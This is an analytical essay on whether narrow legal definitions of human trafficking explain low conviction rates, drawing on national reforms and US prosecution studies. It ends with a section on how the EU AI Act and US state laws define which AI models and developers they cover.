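**Israel** dropped the means element in 2006 to make trafficking easier to prove and the law harder to evade. The 2006 law also extended the offence, which had covered only trafficking for prostitution, to other purposes, including slavery, forced labour and organ removal. Either change could explain a later rise in convictions, while a fall could mean that the law and better policing had deterred traffickers.

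**Belgium** made the same choice in 2005 and changed even more of its law at the same time. It extended its 1995 offence, which had protected only foreigners, to cover Belgian victims. It also separated trafficking from migrant smuggling and counted work in conditions contrary to human dignity as exploitation. Such conditions are easier to prove than forced labour. Nearly all of these changes broadened the offence, so Belgian figures could at best show the combined effect of all the changes.

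The reasons the two governments gave are some evidence. Officials who had dealt with failed cases believed that the means element was preventing convictions, and they had no obvious reason to invent the problem. But they were predicting what the reform would do, so their reasons don't show that it worked.

Dropping the means element may also help prosecutors less than expected, because most laws without one still treat force or deception as grounds for a longer sentence. Belgian prosecutors who want that sentence still have to gather evidence of force or deception. If the evidence falls short, they lose the longer sentence but keep the conviction, whereas under Article 3 they would lose the trafficking case.

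Germany rewrote its trafficking provisions in October 2016, partly to comply with an EU directive. The new law broadened the definition by adding begging, crime and organ removal to the purposes of trafficking. It also created separate offences of forced prostitution and forced labour, which covered some conduct that courts had previously recorded as trafficking. Trafficking convictions could therefore fall even if the courts punished more people. The Criminological Research Institute of Lower Saxony evaluated the reform for the government in 2021 and found that practitioners still considered the provisions complicated and hard to apply.

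Sweden took a different approach in 2018 by adding a fallback offence of human exploitation. It applies to people who exploit others in forced labour, clearly unreasonable working conditions or begging, even if they did not recruit or transport the victim. Convictions for this offence would appear separately in Swedish statistics, so anyone who looked only at trafficking convictions could conclude that the reform had done nothing.

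Hungary is the most interesting case because its law became narrower. Since July 2020, prosecutors there have had to prove a means, such as force or deception, even for child victims. Convictions worldwide also fell by 28% that year, so a drop in Hungary could be due to closed courts. A recovery in 2021 or 2022 as courts reopened could hide a fall in convictions caused by the new definition.

The clearest evidence would come from a reform that affected some victims and not others. Comoros stopped requiring proof of a means for child victims in February 2021 but kept the requirement for adults. If convictions for trafficking children then rose faster than those for trafficking adults, the new definition would be the likely reason, because better policing should have raised both. But Comoros has fewer than a million people and too few cases for the comparison to mean much. The same correction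 in a larger country, such as Indonesia or Brazil, would be a much better test.

### Could England and Scotland settle it?

England kept the travel requirement in 2015 and Scotland dropped it. The two share a border, a currency and an immigration system, but their different rules of evidence make it hard to isolate the effect of the definition. Scottish courts generally require corroboration, meaning support from more than one source for the important facts of a case, and English courts do not. Trafficking victims are often the only witnesses to what happened to them, so Scotland could convict fewer people per head even with a broader offence.

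A fair comparison would also have to combine trafficking prosecutions with those for the fallback offence of slavery and forced labour, which exists separately in both Scotland and England. Much of the difference in definition would then disappear from the figures, because the English forced-labour offence does not require travel.

The greatest obstacle to the comparison is Scotland's small population, about one-eleventh that of England and Wales. If England and Wales convicted 110 people a year, to take a hypothetical figure, Scotland would convict ten at the same rate per head. If Scotland's broader definition raised that by a quarter, it would add two or three convictions a year, but a count that averages ten commonly varies by about three from year to year by chance. The extra convictions would take about eight years of steady figures to stand out, and one large gang trial could distort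 the result.

A difference between the two countries in any single year is therefore not evidence about their definitions, whichever country's figure is higher. A very large effect, such as a doubling, would be detectable much sooner.

### What the cross-country studies measure

Statistical studies of many countries avoid the problem of small numbers. The best known use an index that the economists Cho, Dreher and Neumayer built for *Determinants of Anti-Trafficking Policies* (2014). Using official reports, they scored each country's policies on prosecution, victim protection and prevention. They found that governments with less corruption and more respect for women's rights tended to comply better with the Protocol.

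A country's prosecution score reflects both whether it has laws against trafficking and how it enforces them. The index can therefore show which kinds of countries take trafficking seriously, but not whether countries with narrower definitions enforce their laws less. That would require separate measures of what the law covers and how the courts apply it.

In *The Global Diffusion of Law* (2018), the political scientists Simmons, Lloyd and Stewart found that a state is more likely to make trafficking a crime when neighbouring states have done so, especially if good roads connect them. They attribute this to governments' fear that traffickers will move from a country with a new law to one without. The finding helps explain why states adopt trafficking laws, but it doesn't show how prosecutors use them.

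If countries pass trafficking laws because traffickers are moving in, new laws and rising case numbers will appear together even if the laws have no effect, which makes enforcement hard to study. A study of definitions would have the same problem, because a government that is losing trafficking cases has a reason to broaden its definition of the offence.

Neither study separates the effect of a law's definition from the effect of having a law at all, and neither does UNODC's correlation between the age of laws and the number of convictions. Silver's survey of national laws could supply the missing measure of definitions. A researcher would also need the dates on which each definition changed, and data on convictions under both the trafficking law and fallback offences. The conviction data would probably be the hardest to find.

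### An illustrative calculation

Without a good study, simple arithmetic can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose that 1,000 cases of trafficking under Article 3 occur in a country, and that the authorities detect one in ten and convict someone in 30% of the cases they detect. They would then convict someone in 3% of all cases. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real country.

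| Situation | Cases the law covers | Cases detected | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law, covering 80% of cases | 800 | 80 | 24 |
| Narrow law, with a fallback offence for half of the remaining cases | 900 | 90 | 27 |
| Full coverage | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Narrow law, detection doubled | 800 | 160 | 48 |
| Full coverage, detection doubled | 1,000 | 200 | 60 |

The narrow law results in 24 convictions, six fewer than the possible 30. A fallback offence that applied to half of the missing cases would recover three of the six, provided that police look for those cases and prosecutors win them as often as other cases. One that applied to all of them would recover all six. Doubling detection from 10% to 20% would add 24 convictions under the narrow law, and raising it to just 12.5% would be enough to make up for the narrow definition.

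Convictions equal the number of cases, times the share that the law covers, times the share that police detect, times the share of detected cases that end in conviction. Because these factors multiply, the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect on convictions. Coverage matters less in this example only because it starts at 80% and has little room to rise, while detection starts at 10% and could rise a great deal.

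Doubling detection leads to more convictions than full coverage only when the law already covers more than half of cases. According to Desdemona Despair, 58% of the victims detected in 2024 had been recruited and exploited within one country. A law that required a border crossing would exclude all such cases. If the cases in the example had the same mix, that law would lead to between 12 and 13 convictions. Doubling detection would raise this to about 25, compared with 30 under full coverage.

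The arithmetic may also exaggerate what a broader law would add, because it assumes that the missing cases are as easy to win as the others. If they were harder to win to the same degree that forced labour cases appear harder than sexual exploitation cases, prosecutors would win about one of them instead of six.

On the other hand, it leaves out the benefit that Israel and Belgium hoped for. Besides changing how many cases the law covers, dropping the means element makes those cases easier to prove. If this raised the conviction rate among detected cases from 30% to 40%, even a law covering only 800 cases would produce 32 convictions. An element that prosecutors struggle to prove may therefore matter more than a gap in coverage, which is a reason to consider them separately when asking whether a law is too narrow.

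### The definition also decides what gets counted

A deeper problem with using trafficking convictions to judge definitions is that the definition determines which convictions count as trafficking. Suppose two countries each punish 30 people for the same conduct. The country with a broad law convicts all 30 of trafficking, while the country with a narrow law convicts 24 of trafficking and six of forced labour or offences against children. The first country appears to have 25% more trafficking convictions, although both punished the same number of people.

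Dividing convictions by detected victims does not solve this and can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the second country has no fallback offence, so the other six traffickers go free. If its police record only victims who fit the national definition, the uncovered cases drop out of both figures. The country then has 24 convictions from 80 recorded cases, while the country with the broad law has 30 from 100. Both rates are 30%, even though the narrow law let six traffickers go.

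A broad law can inflate the count too. Prosecutors did not accuse Matyas Pis of coercion, but his conviction in Belfast still added to the British total. That increase is not evidence that the authorities had become better at catching the people the Protocol was written to target.

Gangs have forced large numbers of people to defraud strangers from guarded compounds, most famously in South-East Asia. Bastión's *Trata de personas* (2026), an article from a Uruguayan website about the new Global Report, explains that police often record these people as suspects or deport them for fraud. They are then counted as fraud offenders instead of trafficking victims. Trafficking for forced crime made up 8% of detected victims worldwide in 2024, but the true share may therefore be much higher. A broad definition cannot prevent this mistake, because forced crime can already be trafficking under Article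 3.

UNODC and the International Organization for Migration are developing a common classification for official trafficking data. Separately, they are working with the International Labour Organization and the University of Georgia on a statistical definition for estimating how common trafficking is. If governments adopt such standards, researchers could count the same conduct in every country, whatever each criminal code calls it. Many countries now struggle even to reconcile the figures of their own agencies.

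### How much could the narrower laws explain?

A simple calculation can still put a rough limit on the effect. Suppose each of the 31 narrower laws in Silver's count of 188 countries and territories produces a fifth fewer convictions than a full definition would, and no fallback offence makes up any of the difference. If the 31 jurisdictions are otherwise typical, correcting all of their laws would raise the worldwide total by about 3%. They include India, Indonesia and Brazil and hold about a third of the world's population, so weighting them by population raises the figure to about 7%.

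A loss of one-fifth is probably too high for most of the 31. Twenty of them are on the list because they require proof of a means when the victim is a child. Children made up 38% of detected victims in 2022, so losing a fifth of all cases would mean losing more than half of those involving children. Prosecutors would have to be unable to prove force, deception or abuse of vulnerability in any of the lost cases. That may happen in some countries but seems unlikely in most.

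The estimate leaves out narrow laws that Silver did not count, such as those that omit certain purposes. It also leaves out any cases that police never open because an element of the offence is hard to prove. Even if including these doubled the estimate, the effect would be smaller than the 24% rise in convictions between 2022 and 2024. Narrower definitions probably prevent some convictions, but they cannot be the main reason why convictions are few, because convictions are also few in most countries whose definitions are at least as broad as the Protocol's.

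This claim is about the world as a whole and does not hold for every country. The trafficking offences of Libya and Hong Kong do not cover forced labour, so better policing could not produce trafficking convictions for it there.

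## What else keeps trafficking convictions low, and would a broader definition help?

Governments rarely blame their trafficking laws for the shortage of convictions. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is a security body whose 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe. For the OSCE's *Survey Report 2026* (2026), 48 governments described what stops them from investigating and prosecuting traffickers effectively. About 60% of respondents named victims' unwillingness to cooperate, the most common of 16 obstacles. The second most common was a lack of evidence beyond the victim's testimony, and the third was the victim's departure or deportation. Eighteen governments cited poor understanding of trafficking, 16 a lack of staff and 12 the low priority of such cases. Legislation ranked fifteenth, named by at most five governments.

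That low ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any of these governments had a narrow law to complain about. Of the OSCE's 57 states, only Hungary and the United Kingdom are on Silver's lists of laws narrower than Article 3. Officials may also find it easier to blame reluctant witnesses than laws their own ministries drafted. Researchers can check the officials' answers against case files.

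### Coercion and testimony

The most detailed case-file research comes from the United States, where Congress made trafficking a federal crime in 2000 and all fifty states later passed their own trafficking laws. It is by Amy Farrell, a criminologist at Northeastern University, and her colleagues. *Identifying Challenges to Improve the Investigation and Prosecution* (Farrell, McDevitt and colleagues, 2012) examined how police and prosecutors in twelve counties handled trafficking cases. The study used 140 closed case files and 166 interviews, according to *Improving the Investigation and Prosecution of State and Local Human Trafficking Cases* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study. The researchers chose counties where police had already investigated trafficking, so the results do not represent the whole country.

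The files suggest that coercion is hard to prove mainly because evidence is scarce. The researchers checked each file for signs of ten kinds of trafficking conduct, such as using the law to threaten a victim. Prosecuted suspects whose files showed such threats were found guilty only slightly more often than the others (73% compared with 70%). Signs that the suspect had harmed the victim made even less difference. But courts convicted 78% of suspects when there was physical evidence and 62% when there was none. The rate was 80% when several agencies had worked together and 53% when they had not. These comparisons don't allow for other differences between the cases, and they count convictions for any offence.

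*The Prosecution of State-Level Human Trafficking Cases in the United States* (Farrell, DeLateur and colleagues, 2016) used the same counties' files to analyse 150 suspects whom state or local police had arrested. About a third of the cases had nothing to support the victim's account. Suspects whose cases showed more signs of trafficking were no more likely to be charged with trafficking, and they were less likely to be charged with other crimes. If the definition were the main obstacle, the cases that fitted it best should have been the most likely to lead to a trafficking charge. However, the statistical model includes many factors for such a small sample, and some of its estimates are implausibly large.

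Prosecutors say the means element matters in some cases. *Prosecuting Trafficking in Persons Cases* (Lugo-Graulich, Myrent and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of American prosecutors. One reason they gave for accepting a guilty plea to a different offence was that they could prove that offence but not the force, fraud or coercion that most states' trafficking laws require.

Seventy per cent of the prosecutors relied mainly on the victim's testimony. The most common obstacles to getting it were intimidation and unstable housing, followed closely by victims not wanting to endure a trial. Only 8% of those invited took part in the survey, and they were probably more interested in trafficking than those who didn't. Lugo-Graulich and colleagues also studied four large counties with specialised trafficking units. Even there, over seven to nine years, prosecutors had completed only seven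 trials in which no victim testified.

Besides fear, practical obstacles can keep victims from testifying. A police officer told Farrell and colleagues about victims without phones who kept moving and sometimes went back to their exploiters. State cases could take two years, long enough for prosecutors to lose touch with a witness. Victims without legal status may no longer be in the country by then. One Midwestern prosecutor said that "the majority of them are deported administratively", especially when a case had only one victim.

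Some police forces arrest victims to keep them available as witnesses. In the 2016 analysis, suspects were more likely to face charges when police had arrested a victim. The article gives two figures for how often this happened, nearly a third of cases in one passage and 59% in another. Officers said they had nowhere else safe to house victims, especially minors, and that the threat of a prostitution charge persuaded some to talk. Interviewees also worried about the long-term harm to victims.

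### Recognition, money and corruption

A trafficking case can reach a prosecutor only if someone recognises it. Farrell and colleagues cite a national survey in which three-quarters of police leaders thought trafficking was rare or non-existent in their area. In another survey, covering states that already had trafficking laws, 44% of police and half of prosecutors said their state had no such law or that they didn't know of one. Both surveys are more than fifteen years old, and awareness has probably improved since. One prosecutor admitted to finding the state's trafficking offence by flipping through the code, looking for a more serious charge than pandering, the crime of arranging someone's prostitution.

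Training can help. In one western county, vice officers at first insisted that all the local prostitutes worked for themselves. State officials returned several times to teach them what signs to look for and offered to screen their cases, and trafficking cases gradually began to come in.

Money limits how many cases the authorities can pursue. A prosecutor in a large southern jurisdiction told the researchers that he could drive around and pick out a dozen places to investigate for labour trafficking. The area had two full-time local investigators for all types of trafficking. Lugo-Graulich and colleagues found that the Manhattan district attorney's office, which is unusually well funded, accepted about 37 trafficking-related cases a year per 100,000 residents, compared with about three in Miami and one or fewer in San Diego and St Paul. Local differences in crime and in what each office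 counts could explain some of that gap, but probably not all. In *Assessing the Impact of State Human Trafficking Legislation*, Farrell, Bouché and Wolfe also linked arrests and prosecutions to more comprehensive state laws that came with investment.

Corruption is harder to assess. The OSCE's list of obstacles does not include it, and a government would be unlikely to report it anyway. Cho, Dreher and Neumayer found a link between corruption and weak compliance, but that does not show how many cases fail because someone bribed an official.

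Officials may also protect an industry without taking bribes. One prosecutor in a southern state suspected that federal colleagues avoided labour cases on horse and tobacco farms because they did not want to damage important local businesses. If that is right, the obstacle is political, and a broader definition of trafficking would not remove it.

### When prosecutors charge something else

Even when police recognise trafficking, prosecutors who take the case often charge the suspect with another crime. Among 100 suspects charged in state courts in the twelve counties, 10% faced a general trafficking charge, 7% a sex-trafficking charge and none a labour-trafficking charge. The most common charge was compelling or promoting prostitution, at 41%.

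More comprehensive trafficking laws did not obviously change this. About 15% of the suspects charged in state court faced a trafficking charge in counties whose states had comprehensive laws, compared with about 32% where the law was basic. The groups are small, and "comprehensive" refers to provisions such as training and victim services as well as to the offence. *New Laws But Few Cases* (Farrell, McDevitt and Owens, 2014) reports that prosecutors met similar obstacles under different kinds of state law.

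Suppose police arrest a man who lives off the prostitution of a 22-year-old woman. She says he beats her when she tries to leave. The prosecutor can charge him with trafficking, which requires proof of coercion, or with promoting prostitution, which requires proof only that he arranged or profited from it. The woman is the only witness to the beatings, but hotel receipts and online advertisements could prove the lesser charge without her testimony.

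The prosecutor then compares the expected sentence for each charge. In a hypothetical case, trafficking would bring ten years in prison with a 40% chance of conviction, and promoting prostitution would bring five years with a 90% chance. The expected sentences are four years and four and a half years, so the lesser charge is better. The trafficking charge becomes worthwhile only if its chance of conviction rises above 45%, which could happen if the law dropped the coercion requirement.

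The trafficking charge is also harder to use because it is unfamiliar. Lawyers and judges who work together develop a shared sense of the sentence a familiar crime deserves, which helps them agree plea bargains. They have no "going rate" for a new offence. Prosecutors who took trafficking cases to trial had to write their own jury instructions, and one said that colleagues asked why anyone would bother with "this goofy human trafficking statute".

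A prosecutor can also file both charges, then drop the trafficking charge if the defendant agrees to plead guilty to the other. Lugo-Graulich and colleagues found that a plea to an alternative charge was the most common outcome.

A trafficking victim may lose official recognition when prosecutors charge a different crime. Under American federal law, foreign trafficking victims who help investigators, or who are under eighteen, can qualify for a special visa and the benefits available to refugees. The visa does not require a trafficking conviction, so a different charge does not automatically rule it out. But a woman whose file describes a pandering case, and perhaps her own arrest for prostitution, has less official evidence that she was trafficked. A Midwestern service provider raised the same concern about recognition more broadly, and feared that such charges also limited resources for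 victims.

Victims may also lose compensation. After a federal trafficking conviction, the court must order the trafficker to compensate the victim, but it may not have to after a conviction for a different crime. Victims can still sue, if they can find a lawyer and the trafficker has money.

Even a trafficking conviction often brings victims little money. Of the 43 governments that told the OSCE what their law says about assets confiscated from traffickers, 25 said the assets can go towards compensating victims. Only 21 governments described what they had done with the assets over the previous four years. Eleven of them had used the assets to compensate victims, while 18 had put money into the general state budget.

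**The sentence** can be shorter or longer. Lugo-Graulich and colleagues compared average prison terms in samples of cases from the four counties:

| County | Years in prison, trafficking charge | Years in prison, other charge |
|---|---|---|
| New York (Manhattan) | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Ramsey (St Paul) | 14.7 | 8.9 |
| San Diego | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Miami-Dade | 10.4 | 14.0 |

The samples are small, and Lugo-Graulich and colleagues describe the two averages as similar in Miami and in St Paul. Prosecutors probably save the trafficking charge for their worst cases, which would make the charge look harsher than it is.

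The comparison can vary within one state, as a western prosecutor explained to Farrell and colleagues. He had won the state's first trafficking case, with sentences of four to 17 years, but did not expect to use the law again for minors. The trafficking law required proof of force, fraud or coercion even for a child, a departure from Article 3 that Silver also found in 20 countries. The state had since raised the penalty for promoting a child's prostitution to at least eight and a half years, without requiring proof of coercion. But promoting an adult's prostitution brought only 21 to 27 months, even if the pimp had beaten her.

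**The statistics** leave out trafficking cases that are charged as other crimes. In the twelve counties, a count of trafficking charges in state courts would have missed about five of every six suspects. Nearly 60% of governments in the OSCE survey either did not systematically track cases that became other crimes or did not answer the question, so many may be unable to correct such a count. Low figures can then keep convictions low, because police stop bringing trafficking cases when they see prosecutors turn them down, and prosecutors who see few cases don't ask for training or specialist staff.

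Substitution may have become less common in the United States since Farrell's cases, which date from 2010 or earlier. Of the convictions that 70 prosecutors' offices reported to Lugo-Graulich and colleagues, 80% involved a trafficking charge and 84% an alternative charge, so at least 64% involved both. But offices that keep such figures and are willing to share them are probably keener than most to pursue trafficking cases.

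### The case against a broader definition

Janie Chuang, a law professor at American University, argues in *Exploitation Creep and the Unmaking of Human Trafficking Law* (2013) that the concept of trafficking is already too broad. She uses "exploitation creep" to mean describing abuses as more extreme than they legally are. She says the US government has promoted the idea that all forced labour is trafficking and all trafficking is slavery. If that were so, there would be little need for a separate legal concept of trafficking.

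Chuang gives the example of a Chinese migrant who pays a recruiter $25,000 to reach the United States, then works 18 hours a day for three years, almost unpaid, to clear the debt. He could be a trafficking victim or someone who accepted a terrible bargain. An undocumented coworker does the same work because the employer threatens to have him deported, but nobody recruited him or brought him to the country for the job. Both men are plainly badly treated, but it is not clear that either case is trafficking.

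Chuang worries that when governments call such cases trafficking, anti-trafficking agencies compete with labour inspectors for the same work. Chuang also worries that governments then concentrate on punishing individual employers and neglect the labour and migration rules that leave workers open to abuse. In the OSCE region, for instance, only 20 of 54 governments let foreign workers change employers without a new visa.

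The migrant's case also shows why "abuse of a position of vulnerability" is a difficult means to apply. Under the negotiators' note, it depends on whether the person had a "real and acceptable" alternative. He could have stayed at home and remained poor, and judges may disagree about whether that was acceptable. They may also disagree about whether the employer must have deliberately exploited his poverty or only known about it. UNODC considered the phrase difficult enough to publish a separate paper on it in 2012.

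Vague wording may not even help prosecutors. Farrell and colleagues suggest that prosecutors avoid charges whose outcome they can't predict. If so, a broad but vague definition could cover many cases and still produce few charges.

Removing the means element would avoid that uncertainty, but then only the purpose would separate trafficking from an ordinary bad job or from helping a willing adult into sex work. In Belgium, an employer whose working conditions are contrary to human dignity could be a trafficker without having deceived or coerced anyone. UNODC therefore has good reason to advise keeping all three elements.

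GRETA, which monitors the Council of Europe's trafficking convention, warned that Hungary's old offence could hinder cooperation with other countries because it didn't require means such as force or deception. The risk is small in a case of forced prostitution, which both Hungary and the other country would punish. It is larger in a case like Matyas Pis's in Belfast, where prosecutors alleged no coercion.

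A broad law can lead police to target the wrong people. In an editorial for the Anti-Trafficking Review issue *Fifteen Years of the UN Trafficking Protocol* (2015), Jacqueline Bhabha reports that many states have harmed sex workers and irregular migrants through raids and border checks meant to stop trafficking. One contributor to the issue says raids in Singapore increased convictions of vulnerable workers. Broad definitions provide a justification for such raids, though governments may want to carry them out anyway.

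Supporters of a wide definition have some good replies. Some of what Chuang calls creep is arguably in Article 3 already. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Janie A. Chuang* (2015), she objects partly to people applying the word "trafficking" to forced labour without movement, but on UNODC's reading the treaty has never required movement. The political scientist Clifford Bob argues in *Reframing Exploitation Creep to Fight Human Trafficking* (2015) that such creep is common in many fields. Chuang also accepts that the trafficking label brings money and attention, which labour campaigners have begun to use.

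Chuang warns against definitions that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad, in a passage quoted in *A Crossroads in the Fight Against Human Trafficking* (Bravo, 2015). Calling trafficking "slavery" can make the concept too narrow, since officials who expect to find slaves may overlook workers whose employer controls them through debt.

### When would a wider definition raise convictions?

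In one case Farrell and colleagues describe, the definition was an obstacle. A woman in a southern state answered an advertisement for a housekeeper. The family took her to a remote house, made her work without pay, physically abused her and threatened her with deportation. She saw a television advertisement by an anti-trafficking group, borrowed a child's phone and called for help. A police officer who had recently attended a training course watched the group remove her from the house and suspected labour trafficking.

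The victim had sought help and an officer had recognised the crime. But the state's trafficking law did not cover labour, and the police department's lawyer advised that the most they could do was bring a civil claim for unpaid wages. A broader state law would have let a local prosecutor charge trafficking. That might not have been enough, because federal law did cover forced labour and federal prosecutors still declined the case.

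If the western prosecutor's state stopped requiring proof of coercion for child victims, trafficking convictions might rise without anyone new going to prison, because he can already convict the same pimps of promoting a child's prostitution. The benefits would be recognition for the victims and more accurate statistics.

For adult victims, dropping the means element should help when prosecutors can prove everything except coercion. Suppose 100 recognised cases include ten of this kind and 30 that fail because the victim disappears. The reform could add up to ten trafficking convictions but would do little for the other 30, since prosecutors would still need evidence of exploitation. If courts already convict eight of the ten traffickers for promoting prostitution, only two more people would be punished.

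A broader definition should make little difference where the law already covers the conduct but the authorities don't use it. *Anti Trafficking Law as a Means of Holding Employers Accountable* (2025) argues that Congress defined labour trafficking broadly enough for the law to help regulate abusive employers. Yet a 2022 report cited in Police Chief Magazine's *Labor Trafficking Vulnerabilities and Victimization* found that 94% of federal trafficking prosecutions were for sex trafficking and only 6% for forced labour.

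*The Underprosecution of Labor Trafficking* describes workers who sued a man named Villanueva, saying he had withheld their immigration documents and threatened them with arrest and deportation to make them work. The court awarded them about $13.5 million. Federal prosecutors had received reports about him, but he was not arrested for another six years, and he exploited many more people in that time. In early 2020 he pleaded guilty to forced labour, which Congress had made a specific crime in 2000.

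## How do AI laws decide which models and developers they cover?

A trafficking law defines a crime, so police and courts decide whether it applies after someone has acted. AI laws mostly impose duties in advance, such as publishing a safety plan, so developers need to know whether a law covers them before anything goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act uses several coverage tests for different purposes, and South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses more than one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three American states with laws on the most powerful models: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws start from the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP.

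| Law | What it covers | Who has the heaviest duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do a wide range of tasks (as a guide, above 10^23 FLOP) | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring, and safety components of some products | Providers of those systems | 2 December 2027 (listed uses), 2 August 2028 (products) |
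| California, SB 53 | General-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, with yearly audits | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Listed high-impact uses, and very large models from 10^26 FLOP | Depends on the use or the model | January 2026 |

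### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's widest test is whether something is an AI system, which the Act defines roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition excludes a payroll program that only applies rules a person wrote, because the program does not infer in this sense. It covers nearly all modern machine learning, but most of the Act's duties depend on narrower tests.

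One of these is for general-purpose models. Such a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, according to the wording reproduced in a collection of legal definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues for Aspen Digital. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave a rule of thumb in its 2025 guidelines: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

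The guidelines allow exceptions to the 10^23 FLOP threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much compute was used to train it, and a versatile model can qualify below the threshold. Adams points out that the Commission has not explained what "competently" means.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties unless their models are in the systemic-risk category.

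Under *Article 51* of the amended Act, as published in the European Commission's web edition, a model enters that category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator then doesn't have to prove what the model can do, much as prosecutors under the Palermo Protocol don't have to prove a means when the victim is a child.

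Providers can challenge the presumption, unlike the rule for children. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider could learn this before a planned training run begins. In its notice, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

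According to a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider's arguments must concern the model's capabilities. The provider could therefore cite poor results on capability tests, but probably not its own small size or careful customers.

The systemic-risk rules can still cover a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but in practice only if someone tests it and finds high-impact capabilities or the Commission decides to designate it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks.

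### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on what they are for, not how much compute was used to train them. An annex lists uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, access to credit, policing, migration and the courts. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even though a far more capable chatbot that recommends films is not.

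The Act makes exceptions for listed uses that pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the example of a system that performs only "a narrow procedural task". The law firm Freshfields notes that providers declare for themselves that an exception applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system, but they need no approval before selling it. A tool that sorts job applications by file type should qualify, but one that profiles applicants cannot, because the Act always counts profiling in a listed area as high-risk.

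A test based on use can also cover people who have never built an AI system. Lenhart gives the example of a teacher who grades students with a general-purpose chatbot. A person who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one can become its provider, with duties meant for software companies. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would count as the provider.

AI can also fall into the high-risk category as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs safety checks under EU law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, narrowed this route. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act's requirements do not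 apply directly, so the separate EU law on machinery now mainly governs AI in those products.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for products, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 for years without the high-risk rules applying to it. The amendments also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

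### What the EU leaves out altogether

According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before an AI system or model goes on the market. It also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This second exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, so it benefits private contractors as well as armies.

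The exclusion depends heavily on the word "exclusively". If a company sells the same face-recognition system to an intelligence service and a city police force, the police force's ordinary use is still subject to the Act. But according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is hard to separate from public security. A police unit that investigates terrorism might plausibly describe its work as either.

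### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material changes by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one large training effort into stages.

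Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

California's law requires all frontier developers to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models. The law therefore covers some activity inside a laboratory that might count as research in Europe.

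California's legislature knew its definition would leave out some dangerous models. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The gap is deliberate, unlike most of the gaps Silver found for child victims.

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue tests. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

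The New York law's penalty clause covers fewer developers than its duties do. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report critical safety incidents, but the clause provides fines only when a large developer fails to do so. The state may have other ways to pressure smaller developers, but the duty looks weak without a fine.

Illinois adds a yearly outside audit for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The audits were to start in 2028 under the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

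### What New York removed

New York's coverage test was quite different when the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to copy larger ones.

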